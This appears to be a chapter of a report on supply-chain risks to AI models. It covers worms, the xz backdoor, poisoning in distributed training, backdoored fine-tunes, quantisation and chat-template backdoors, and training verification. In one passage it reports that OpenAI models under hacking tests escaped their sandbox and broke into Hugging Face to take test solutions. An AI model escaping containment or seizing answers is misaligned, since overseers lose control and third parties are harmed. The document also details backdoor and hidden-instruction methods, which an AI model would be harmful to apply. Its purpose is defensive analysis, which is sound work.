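Miasma is a *worm*, a malicious program that spreads by itself. It steals a programmer's credentials and uses them to infect other projects that the programmer can change. Microsoft (2026) reported that attackers had broken into a build system at the software company Red Hat and published 32 infected packages through the company's normal publishing process. The packages carried authentic provenance records.

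The records correctly showed that the packages came from Red Hat's build system, but they didn't show that anyone at Red Hat had approved the contents. Security Affairs' *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories* points out that such records can't detect an attacker who uses a maintainer's stolen credentials. Microsoft also found that the worm forged records when it republished a victim's other packages. A valid record is therefore not enough reason to trust a package, though a missing record is a good reason to reject a package that normally has one.

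On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds. *AI Security Incident Case*, a report by the security company NSFOCUS, traces the worm attack to a contributor's account that the attackers had already used on 19 May to infect a Microsoft package called durabletask. Either nobody had replaced the account's credentials in the 17 days since, or the worm had stolen them again.

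NSFOCUS says that the attackers added settings files to the durabletask repository. These files made AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, run the worm when a programmer opened the project. The programmer didn't have to install or run anything, because the tools apply a project's settings automatically. This is a serious risk for AI developers whose staff write code with such tools.

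It is unclear how far this method spread at Microsoft. HaystackID says the public record doesn't establish whether the disabled repositories contained the code aimed at AI tools, so the figure of 73 is a better measure of GitHub's response than of the infection. One of the disabled repositories was called llm-fine-tuning. If it was infected, a programmer who opened a copy could have lost the passwords to their own training data and checkpoints.

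### How the xz attacker earned trust

The attackers in the LiteLLM and Miasma cases stole their access, but an attacker can also persuade a project's maintainers to grant it. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the volunteer who maintained xz, a compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained that the volunteer was slow and pressed him to share the work. He eventually let Jia Tan publish releases. In early 2024, after more than two years of mostly ordinary contributions, Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor that could have given its owner control of many Linux servers.

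The malicious code was in a binary archive, which people can't read as ordinary text. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks after the first bad release, while investigating why logging in to a computer took half a second longer than usual.

A project should therefore keep reviewing its long-standing contributors, and nobody should be able to publish a release alone. PyPI also advises projects not to accept binary files from contributors. Most software projects can follow this advice, but a project that trains models can't, because it depends on checkpoints, which nobody can read, and on datasets too large for anyone to read in full.

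### From a stolen password to altered weights

Nobody has reported that any of these attacks altered a released model. Most of the malicious code looked for credentials, and the code in Ultralytics mined cryptocurrency. This is only mildly reassuring because altered weights would be harder to notice than a slow computer or a stolen password. Someone who stole a password to a developer's storage could also use it months later, when the developer would have little reason to connect its use to the theft.

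An attacker who wants to change a model through a package will probably have to use the package to steal an employee's credentials, then use those to do whatever that employee could do. Controls on insiders, such as two-person approval for new weights, therefore also protect against malicious packages. They don't help if the package runs on the training machines, where it could alter the data or the weights without anyone's credentials.

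Developers can make the first step harder in several ways:

- **Fixing versions.** The developer lists the exact version and hash of every package, so a new release can't get in unnoticed. This protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of software. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations simply fetched the latest version.
- **Waiting.** PyPI suggests not installing anything less than about three days old. This would have kept out the bad LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked within three hours, but not the xz backdoor. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the developer needs a way to let those through.
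- **Separating machines.** The machine that tries out new packages shouldn't hold passwords to the checkpoints. LiteLLM's leaders named their shared build system as one cause of the attack, and OWASP recommends keeping data preparation and training in separate areas with their own access rules.

A fully open project may publish its list of package versions, which lets outsiders check whether each package is pinned to a specific version. An attacker can use the same list to choose a package to compromise. With a closed model, or an open-weight model whose training code is private, an assessor has to ask the developer whether package versions are pinned.

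### Experiments and code in open projects

At Marin, outsiders can propose experiments as well as changes to the code. They describe each experiment in a public discussion, reviewers check its code before it runs, and anyone can follow the results. Most experiments use small models, so they don't directly alter the weights that the project releases. But the project uses the results to decide how to train its large models, so results that favour a poisoned dataset could lead the project to adopt it.

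Suppose the nutmeg merchant proposes adding 100,000 recipes to the training data. His change to the code is a single line with the dataset's name and address. He also trains a small model on the recipes and truthfully reports that it answers cooking questions better. A reviewer can confirm that the line works and repeat the experiment, but neither check would reveal the few hundred recipes that mention grandmother's Tuesday pan. The reviewer needs to treat the change as new data and check its contributors and sources, as with any other dataset. The line should also include a hash of the dataset, or the merchant could replace the recipes after the project has approved them.

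A project's public history shows an assessor who approves changes, whether those people ask questions first, and whether anyone approves their own work. It may not show how maintainers decide whom to trust with approval, which is what the xz attacker exploited.

### Examples from untrusted machines

Some open projects let strangers contribute computing power. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, to reason through reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems. Volunteers' machines ran the current model and sent back its attempted answers, and trusted machines used those answers to update the weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). A volunteer could therefore influence the model only through the answers they submitted.

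A dishonest volunteer might run a smaller model to save money, or submit text written for some other purpose. The project checked for this with a method called TOPLOC. As a model writes, it produces internal numbers called *activations*. The volunteer's software makes a compact fingerprint of some of them every 32 tokens. A trusted checker then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprints. Different processors give slightly different numbers, so TOPLOC allows for small differences, which an ordinary hash can't do.

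Making the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by only about 1%. Checking an answer can be up to 100 times faster than writing it, because the checker can process the whole text at once, while the model has to write one token at a time. The project can save more work by checking a random sample. If it checks one answer in ten, a volunteer who submits 50 detectably fake answers has only about a 0.5% chance of getting them all through:

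(1 − 0.1)^50 ≈ 0.005

Tests of the method are encouraging. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports an experiment in which the checker accepted every answer from the expected model, which calculated with 32-bit numbers, and rejected every answer from a copy that used less precise 16-bit numbers. That difference is fairly subtle, but a volunteer who wants to corrupt the model could cheat in ways the tests don't cover.

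One way to cheat is to write the text with a small model and then run it through the correct model to get a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues look for this by checking how likely the correct model was to choose each token, since another model's text contains more tokens that the correct model would rarely choose. They also assign the problems by a fixed formula, so volunteers can't pick easy ones, and check that answers haven't been cut short.

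These checks are better at establishing which model wrote an answer than whether the answer deserves its score. The volunteers' machines also ran the programs that the model wrote, and one of the project's checks required reported scores to fall within set limits. That check would catch a score of 900 out of 100, but not a passing score for a program that had failed. An assessor should ask whether a trusted machine recalculates the scores. A volunteer might also generate many genuine answers and submit only the ones they like. This has little effect when the model is learning arithmetic, but it could matter if the model were learning to recommend products.

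### Weight updates from untrusted machines

Pretraining on strangers' machines gives contributors more direct influence, because their calculations go into the updates to the model's weights. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model pretrained over the internet on computers that anyone could contribute. Each participant trained a copy of the model for a while, then sent back a compressed summary of how the weights should change. A system called Gauntlet scored these contributions, largely by estimating how much each one reduced the model's loss.

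This is a sensible way to reject useless work, but weak evidence that an update is clean. An update could score well by improving the model's predictions on ordinary text while also planting a backdoor. To judge the danger, researchers would have to try planting backdoors in a similar training run and report how many got past the checks.

*Agora* (2026) describes another public run, in which 330 contributors' machines helped train a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. Most contributors used consumer graphics processors, and the project's operators supplied a few machines. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset. Anyone can search that text for poison, but the search wouldn't reveal whether a contributor had falsified calculations. Someone assessing such a model has to examine the checks on contributors' machines as closely as the data.

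Closed developers don't normally accept computing power from strangers, though many rent it from cloud companies. Those companies have contracts and reputations to protect, but a cloud employee who controls the machines may be able to do more damage than any of Agora's volunteers. The rental contract should specify who at the cloud company can access the training machines.

### Outsiders who work with closed developers

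Outsiders also contribute code and research to closed models, usually under contract. Some vendors sell *training environments*, such as a simulated online shop in which an agent practises handling orders. Each comes with a grader that scores the agent's work. If the merchant sold a simulated grocery whose grader gave a few extra points for restocking nutmeg, the agent would learn to buy too much of it. He would not need access to the weights, because the developer's own training would change them.

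An environment is also software, so it could attack the machine that runs it. The developer should run it where it can't reach passwords or checkpoints. INTELLECT-2 isolated the programs its model wrote, but Jaghouar and colleagues warn that harder tasks, such as those needing file access, would require stronger isolation.

The developer can at least read the grader's code. It can also submit pairs of solutions that differ in one respect, such as the amount of nutmeg, and compare their scores. This comparison finds only biases that somebody thinks to test for, and it is harder when the grader is a language model. OWASP recommends that developers keep a history of changes to scoring rules and have different people write, review and deploy them. If the vendor can update an environment after the developer has approved it, the developer needs to repeat the review.

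Contractors and visiting researchers with accounts on the developer's systems count as insiders, and their accounts should have an expiry date. A visiting researcher may leave behind a script or training method that staff use for years, so somebody needs to review it before the researcher goes.

External testers usually only need to send the model prompts and read its answers. They can't change the weights this way, but a careless or dishonest tester could lead the developer to release a bad model. Testers have more influence if the developer later trains on their test questions or uses their scores to choose checkpoints. Some tests require training the model further, which the tester should do on a separate copy that the developer never deploys.

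Closed developers know whom they hired and can sue a vendor that cheats them. But Mercor's contracts with its customers didn't stop attackers from getting into its systems. The public can't see which vendors contributed to a closed model or what the developer checked. At a project like Marin, a contributor may be anonymous, but anyone can read the proposed change and the discussion about it.

### What many reviewers can catch

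Supporters of open development often borrow the open-source software argument that enough reviewers will find any bug. Zingg and colleagues accept this argument for training code but think it works much less well for data and weights.

Code is the easiest of the three to assess because people write it to be read. An attacker can poison a model by choosing which examples it trains on or changing their order, even if every example is harmless. The code that loads the data controls the selection and order, so a reviewer has a reasonable chance of noticing the manipulation. For most closed and open-weight models, only the developer's staff can review this code.

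Even for ordinary software, the evidence is mixed. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of security flaws. Reading the source code wouldn't have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases, because the attackers added their code only to the published packages. The xz attacker hid code in a file that reviewers couldn't easily read.

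Openness was more helpful once the attacks were under way. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. Freund could trace his slow logins to xz because he could examine the program. LiteLLM's staff could also confirm that nobody had tampered with their earlier releases by comparing them with the public source code. Users can't check a model's weights against its training code and data in the same way.

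Extra reviewers help less with data than with code because datasets are so large. Most projects can find a few people to read a proposed code change, but very few could organise the thousands of volunteers needed to find a few hundred poisoned documents among a billion.

Reviewers can only check model weights by running tests. A larger group of people will try more unusual prompts on a downloaded model, but they may still miss a backdoor's trigger.

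Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. Programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending everyone the new version. Zingg and colleagues warn that further training may teach a model to hide a fault instead of removing it, and that retraining the model from scratch may be the only sure repair. A volunteer who finds a backdoor in an open-weight model can warn its users the same day, but they may have to stop using the model until the developer trains a new one.

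## Following the weights from the developer to the user

Users can run a compromised model even if the developer released a clean one, because other people may alter copies along the way. An open-weight model often passes through several strangers before anyone runs it. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, but users can't check what is running there.

### What a download contains

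A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. The largest hold the weights. Smaller ones hold settings, a *tokenizer*, which cuts text into the fragments that the model reads, and a *chat template*, which arranges a conversation in the format that the model learned during training. Some models also come with program code. An attacker can tamper with a download in three ways:

- **Malicious code** runs on the user's computer, often as soon as they load the model. It can steal passwords even if the model's answers are perfectly normal.
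- **Altered weights** change how the model behaves. They are only numbers, so a virus scanner has nothing to find.
- **Altered accompanying files** change what the model reads before it answers. The weights can be identical to the developer's.

Malicious code is the easiest of these to guard against. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), F5 Labs researchers warned that people have often shared models as Pickle files, which can run code when opened. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers and labels, so opening a file runs no code. If a model also needs its own program code, the user still has to trust that code separately. Researchers have designed an attack in which such code makes a model memorise secrets while the user fine-tunes it, so that the attacker can extract them later.

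Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. The count covers only code that JFrog recognised and doesn't show how many people downloaded those models. F5 Labs advises against treating a platform's own scan as a guarantee. A user can limit the damage by first opening an unfamiliar model on a machine that stores no passwords and has no internet connection. Isolation doesn't protect against altered weights, which work just as well on such a machine.

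### From the official file to a copy on a laptop

Suppose a restaurant owner wants to run Qwen 3 on a laptop. The official files may be too large, so he looks for a smaller version and finds dozens, most made by people he has never heard of. The table shows what could have changed before the model answers his first question.

| Step | What can change | What a file hash reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Official release** | Nothing, unless someone breaks into the developer's account or the platform. | A match shows that the download is the file the developer published. |
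| **Re-upload** | Anything. | A match with the official hash shows an exact copy. A mismatch shows a change, but not what changed. |
| **Fine-tuned version** | The weights, and often the template. | The hash never matches the original's. It can only confirm that the user has the fine-tuner's file. |
| **Compressed version** | Nearly every weight, and any template in the same file. | The same, unless the user repeats the compression and gets an identical file. |
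| **Merged version** | Nearly every weight, with contributions from several models. | The same, unless the user repeats the merge. |
| **The program that runs the model** | The system prompt, the template and the settings. | Nothing. The user has to check the program separately. |

A matching hash is useful only if the official hash came from the developer, since a page that offers an altered file can also display that file's hash. A *cryptographic signature* is stronger, because only someone with the developer's private key can produce one. Testing a model's behaviour doesn't show whether the file is the developer's. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check the signature before running such tests, according to Help Net Security's summary of their joint guidance, and to record the model's integrity as an open risk if it has no signature.

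Signatures don't help a user who picks the wrong publisher. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration. The French company Mithril Security edited an EleutherAI model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI". Anyone who didn't notice the missing "h" would have thought they had the original.

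Users expect a fine-tuned model's weights to differ from the original's, so a mismatched hash doesn't worry them, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide a malicious change. One popular change is *abliteration*, which finds the internal pattern that makes a model refuse requests and removes it. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a wider search, which followed the links between fine-tuned, merged or compressed models and found more than 11,000 that lacked the usual refusals. These figures measure an advertised change, not hidden backdoors, but they show that many people will accept altered weights from a stranger.

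Compression usually means *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer digits so the model needs less memory. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically release full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed files that most people use. In April 2026, Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common compressed format.

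The restaurant owner could avoid relying on the volunteer by compressing the official weights himself. He should then test the compressed version, because even honest compression can weaken a model's safety training while leaving its performance intact. Compression can also activate a hidden attack. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes models built to behave well at full size and misbehave once compressed with standard tools. An honest volunteer could therefore download such a model, test it, compress it and unknowingly publish the harmful version.

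People also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two that share the same base. The user of a merged model depends on everyone who trained any part of it. But merging is simple arithmetic, so if the publisher names the exact files and settings, someone else can often repeat the merge and compare hashes. Repeating a fine-tuning run is much less useful, because even an honest repeat rarely gives identical weights.

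### Backdoors planted in copies

Several researchers showed in 2026 how cheaply someone can make a malicious copy of an open-weight model. Katie Paxton-Fear lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned a model to name variables in a certain style even when she told it not to. When that worked, she trained it to write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough, and the process took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends.

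Ten examples is far fewer than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but Paxton-Fear had an easier task because she was fine-tuning her own copy and could choose everything it trained on. Her result is therefore weak evidence of how many examples an outsider would have to slip into a developer's data. The published accounts describe the flaw as appearing reliably and don't mention a trigger. If there was none, a programmer who reviewed code the model wrote would have a fair chance of noticing the flaw.

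Isaac Evans and Cris Thomas, two of her colleagues quoted in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, are more pessimistic. They think having a model's weights gives people almost no ability to predict what it will do.

The security company ProjectDiscovery tested a backdoor with a specific trigger. It fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a rented processor, using a public dataset of 113,000 conversations, and connected the resulting model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for running coding agents. The agent worked normally until a particular greeting appeared. It then fetched a script from an address the researchers controlled, and the script uploaded passwords and private login keys from the project's folder.

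slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, puts the cost at under $50 and gives some detail about where the backdoor was. Training had adjusted about 43 million numbers, equal to 0.6% of the model's size. Most of the effect was in the model's later layers, but when the researchers cancelled the changes there, the backdoor still worked 77% of the time. Finding the main location of a backdoor may therefore not be enough to remove it.

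This demonstration realistically shows what a bad copy could do to a programmer, though it used a fairly small and old model. The theft also depended on the agent's permissions. slabb notes that nothing stood between the model and Codex CLI, so a user who blocked connections to unknown addresses or required manual approval for each command might have stopped the theft.

Other researchers have made the altered part smaller or the trigger harder to spot. An AISLE researcher planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models, and describes triggers that depend on a general concept, so there is no fixed phrase to search for. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe attacked the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall facts by changing only about 0.02% of a model's weights. A user who had the official hash could still detect the change by comparing it with the hash of their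 copy.

These researchers all altered copies of the models, which anyone can do, without breaking into Alibaba, OpenAI or any other original developer or changing the official files. The same goes for the poisoned checkpoints that Minnich and colleagues warned about. Getting people to download a bad copy is harder for an attacker than making one, and the experiments don't show how many people would download it. The download counts of abliterated models suggest that an attacker who offers a feature people want could find plenty of users.

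### Hidden instructions in chat templates

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the chat template, without changing the weights. A language model reads one continuous stream of text, and the template marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. The template is a small program that runs before every answer, and it can contain conditional statements.

Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to such templates. Suppose the nutmeg merchant does the same to the restaurant's copy of Qwen 3:

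1. The owner types a request, and the template checks whether it contains "grandmother's Tuesday pan".
2. If it does, the template adds a hidden instruction to recommend nutmeg, placing it ahead of any system prompt that the owner wrote.
3. The model reads the instruction as if it came from whoever runs the system, and obeys.
4. If the phrase is absent, the template produces exactly the same text as the original.

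The researchers tested the attack on eighteen models from seven families, using four programs for running models. When the trigger appeared, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the attack made models include a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. Pillar Security, where two of the researchers work, puts the number of queries at about 72,000.

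They also tested agents in 3,868 simulated tasks. The hidden instruction got past every defence against malicious instructions in the two benchmarks. Those defences inspect input from users, websites and tools, and the template adds its instruction afterwards. Hugging Face's automated scans also missed the altered files. The scans look mainly for code that could attack the user's computer, and these templates do only what ordinary templates are allowed to do.

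The attack works only if the victim downloads the altered file and runs it with the bundled template. It may also fail on a model that follows instructions poorly. Fogel and colleagues point out that better models may be easier to exploit, because the template relies on the same instruction-following that makes them helpful.

In a GGUF file, the template and the compressed weights share one hash, which won't match anything the original developer published. But the template is readable text, so a user can extract it and compare it with the developer's. This makes changes to the template much easier to detect than changes to the weights. A platform could check templates for everyone, since the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct ones. A small team could read all of those in a few weeks, then check only new ones. Users can also set their software to ignore the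 bundled template and use the official one.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

All these attacks leave the official files unchanged, so a careful user can avoid them by downloading from the developer's own page. This protection depends on the platform being secure, because someone who controlled Hugging Face's systems could in principle replace both an official file and the hash displayed beside it.

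In July 2026, AI agents did get into some of those systems. OpenAI (2026) was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions switched off. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the break-in began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruders collected credentials there and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company found that they had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that people host on the platform). It also checked its own published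 software and found it clean.

OpenAI's account establishes that its models took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, but doesn't address whether they changed any hosted model or dataset. OpenAI describes the models as intent on solving the test, which would give them little reason to alter anyone's weights, but this inference about motive is no substitute for checking the files.

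On this evidence, the intruders read data without authorization, and neither company has reported an altered model. However, "no evidence of tampering" is a weaker claim than a check of every hosted file. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's longer report of 27 July added findings about customers' content, so an assessor should read that report as well. Anyone who recorded a model's hash before July can check whether that model has changed by downloading it again and comparing the hashes.

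### What users of a closed model receive

A closed service usually attaches a model's name to its answers, but the customer has no file to check the name against.

The answer may depend on several things besides the weights. The service usually adds a system prompt, which is where somebody changed Grok's instructions. It may filter the question or the answer, search the web, or send easy questions to a cheaper model. If the customer buys access through another company, that company can add its own instructions. Someone who notices odd behaviour can't easily tell which of these caused it.

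A service might substitute a smaller or more heavily compressed model to save money, or it might substitute a model by mistake. Unless the customer can detect the change, a careful evaluation in March is weak evidence about the model they are using in June.

### Detecting a substituted model

Huang and colleagues told models apart on Chatbot Arena by recognisable patterns in their answers. A customer can use such patterns to *fingerprint* a service, by recording its answers to a fixed set of questions and checking later for changes. This should catch a swap between unrelated models, but compression or slight fine-tuning is much harder to notice.

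Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such cases. A model's answers vary, so one different answer proves nothing. The user instead puts the same questions many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are:

difference = average similarity within the trusted copy's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

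If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as alike as answers from the same set, so the difference is close to zero. The test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per question. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published.

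Those 11 services weren't necessarily dishonest, because compression or an unusual setting could explain the mismatch. But the result shows that a familiar model name is not a reliable description of what a service runs. The test would also miss a backdoor whose trigger wasn't among the questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text-only tests become unreliable when a service substitutes another model for just some of the requests.

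The test also needs a trusted copy of the model, which anyone can have if the model is open-weight but only the developer has if it is closed. A customer of a closed model can compare today's answers with last month's, which may reveal a change but can't show that either set came from the advertised model.

### Closed products built on open weights

Some companies combine the two routes by downloading an open-weight model, changing it and selling access to the result without publishing the new weights. Abliteration AI does this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), Abliteration AI removed much of the model's tendency to refuse so that customers could use it for security testing, and runs the altered version on its own servers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches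 service for uncensored AI models* also covers the launch.

Abliteration AI discloses which model it started from and what it changed, and there is no evidence that it changed anything else. But its customers also have to trust Z.AI, just as BgGPT's users have to trust Google. Abliteration AI could also have added something it didn't disclose, and customers can't examine the weights to find out.

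Customers can compare the service with the published GLM-5.3, but this helps less than it would with an ordinary hosting company, because the two models are supposed to differ and a mismatch could come from either the advertised change or an unadvertised one. They could at least concentrate on questions that removing refusals shouldn't affect. If the altered model recommends a different brand of database, for example, the company ought to explain why.

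Other companies may not name the model their product is built on. An assessor should therefore ask the provider of any closed service whether its model started from someone else's weights and, if so, exactly which version it used and whether it compared the file with the official hash. If the provider can't answer, the assessor can't examine what happened to the model before the provider obtained it.

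### Replacing a bad model

If someone discovers a backdoor in a widely used closed model, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint and protect every customer the same day, as long as that checkpoint is clean. It can also place a filter in front of the model while it works on a better fix. Customers don't have to do anything and may never learn that there was a problem.

The same power lets a closed developer, or an insider with enough access, replace a good model with a bad one for everyone at once. Some services offer dated versions so that customers can avoid sudden changes. These help against accidents, but customers still rely on the developer to keep each version unchanged, and they lose access to it when the developer retires it.

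An open-weight developer can replace the bad file on its page, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. If it required people to register before downloading, it can write to them, but the message won't reach people who got the model from a re-upload or users of fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, some of whom don't know which model theirs came from. The developer could publish a filter that blocks the trigger, but as Zingg and colleagues point out, nobody can make people use a filter on their own computers.

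Users of open weights can prepare for this by recording the name, version and hash of every file they use, including the template, as well as the model theirs was built from. The name alone isn't enough, because the files on a Hugging Face page can change while the name stays the same. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend watching for changes to the pages that distribute a model and for newly reported weaknesses. They suggest surrounding the model with controls that a company can update quickly, such as filters and limits on access, because retraining takes much longer.

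In return, these users can keep a version they have already checked, whatever the developer does later. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first tried closed models, whose safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Nobody outside the company could have changed that copy or switched it off during the investigation without breaking into those machines as well.

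## Checking that the weights came from the stated training run

A user who has the official file must still rely on the developer's account of how the model was trained. With ordinary software, users can often check how a program was built. Researchers have proposed several ways to do the same for models, but none yet works for the largest ones.

### What a signature proves

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash, and a signature shows whose key was used to sign it. Neither shows how the model was trained. If an employee poisons the training data and her company later signs the finished model, the signature will still be valid. The packages that carried the Miasma worm likewise had valid provenance records.

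The current standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025. Signing and checking take three steps:

1. The developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a *manifest*, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
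2. The developer signs the manifest. OpenSSF supports ordinary key pairs, certificates and Sigstore, a service for signing software.
3. The user's software hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, says Google's Kaggle platform is adopting the standard too. Nobody seems to have counted the signed models on Hugging Face. Users also have to check the signatures, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says this is still a manual step when a company's servers download a model.

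According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign a model's weights but not its templates and settings, so an attacker can change a chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder would prevent this, but publishers on open platforms rarely do it. A developer's signature also doesn't cover a compressed copy made by a volunteer, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls a "verifiability gap".

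### Why nobody can simply rebuild a model

A programmer who distrusts a finished program can often rebuild it from the published source code. If the project supports *reproducible builds*, a bit-for-bit match between the new file and the official one shows that the official program came from that code. The check usually needs only an ordinary computer.

Repeating a large training run costs far more. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights.

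Even someone who spent that much would probably get slightly different weights. Computers round most numbers after each calculation, so the order of a sum can change the answer. Take a calculator that keeps only three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different types of GPU divide it differently, so their results can differ slightly. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software and random settings. Each type could reproduce its own results, but the three types produced different weights.

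A mismatch therefore can't show whether the developer trained on 300 extra recipes or just used another type of GPU.

### What published data and code leave unproved

Zingg and colleagues argue from this that openness does much less for trust in a model than for trust in a program. For example, a developer could publish a clean collection of recipes but secretly add 300 more to the training data, all of which mention grandmother's Tuesday pan. Volunteers could read every published recipe and every line of code without finding anything wrong, because the only trace of the extra recipes would be in the weights, where nobody can read it.

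Users of a fully open model therefore still have to trust that the developer used the published data and code. An official audit doesn't necessarily help, because a government inspector could approve the data, code and weights without establishing that the weights came from that data and code. Zingg and colleagues worry that such approval would make people too confident.

The argument is convincing, but it matters more for some attacks than for others. If the merchant posts his recipes online and an honest developer collects them, they will be in the published data, where somebody might find them. The missing connection matters when the developer lies or an insider secretly changes the weights. If an insider changes them, an honest company could publish accurate data and code alongside weights that the data and code didn't produce.

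### Repeating part of the run

*Proof-of-learning* describes a way for an auditor to check a training run without repeating all of it. The developer saves frequent checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The auditor chooses a few stretches of training, repeats each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

Honest repeats of a training run vary slightly, so the auditor has to accept small differences, which a forger can exploit. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that found ways to fool the method. It also needs a lot of storage. For GPT-2, an old language model with 117 million weights, it would need more than 140 times as much as the method Srivastava and colleagues propose.

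A later method looks for signs that a checkpoint has recently seen the data its developer claims to have used. It relies on models briefly remembering new examples unusually well, which Srivastava and colleagues say may not always happen. The method resists several of the known forgeries, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B* that neither it nor the earlier method gives certainty, and that both could miss a backdoor planted with a few examples. An attacker may need only 250 documents to plant one, so both methods offer poor protection against this kind of attack.

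### Making every repeat identical

*Verifiable training* removes the rounding differences, so an honest repeat gives exactly the same weights and the auditor can simply compare hashes. Srivastava and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. The developer calculates with more digits than the finished weights need and rounds after each intermediate calculation. This removes most differences between GPUs.
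2. A few results fall so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU would round up and another down. The developer keeps a record of which way it rounded.
3. The developer hashes the checkpoints, then hashes those hashes together in pairs until only one is left. Changing any checkpoint changes this final hash.
4. The auditor repeats the training, copies the recorded rounding where necessary, and computes a final hash in the same way.
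5. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare earlier hashes, halving the disputed part of the run each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find where the disagreement began. A judge then has to repeat only that short stretch.

Srivastava and colleagues fully trained an image model with 23 million weights and fine-tuned GPT-2. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. The developer's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The method works if at least one auditor is honest, but that auditor needs the data and enough computing power to repeat the run. A dishonest developer could choose which way to round borderline results, but the researchers argue that this wouldn't let it plant a backdoor of its choice.

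The largest demonstration is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens. Its developer, Gensyn, runs a marketplace for computing power from untrusted machines, so it has a commercial interest in such checks. Gensyn's software does every sum in a fixed order so that NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors produce identical results. The company published the training data, a hash for every training step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Volunteers can replay individual steps at home, so no single auditor has to repeat the whole run.

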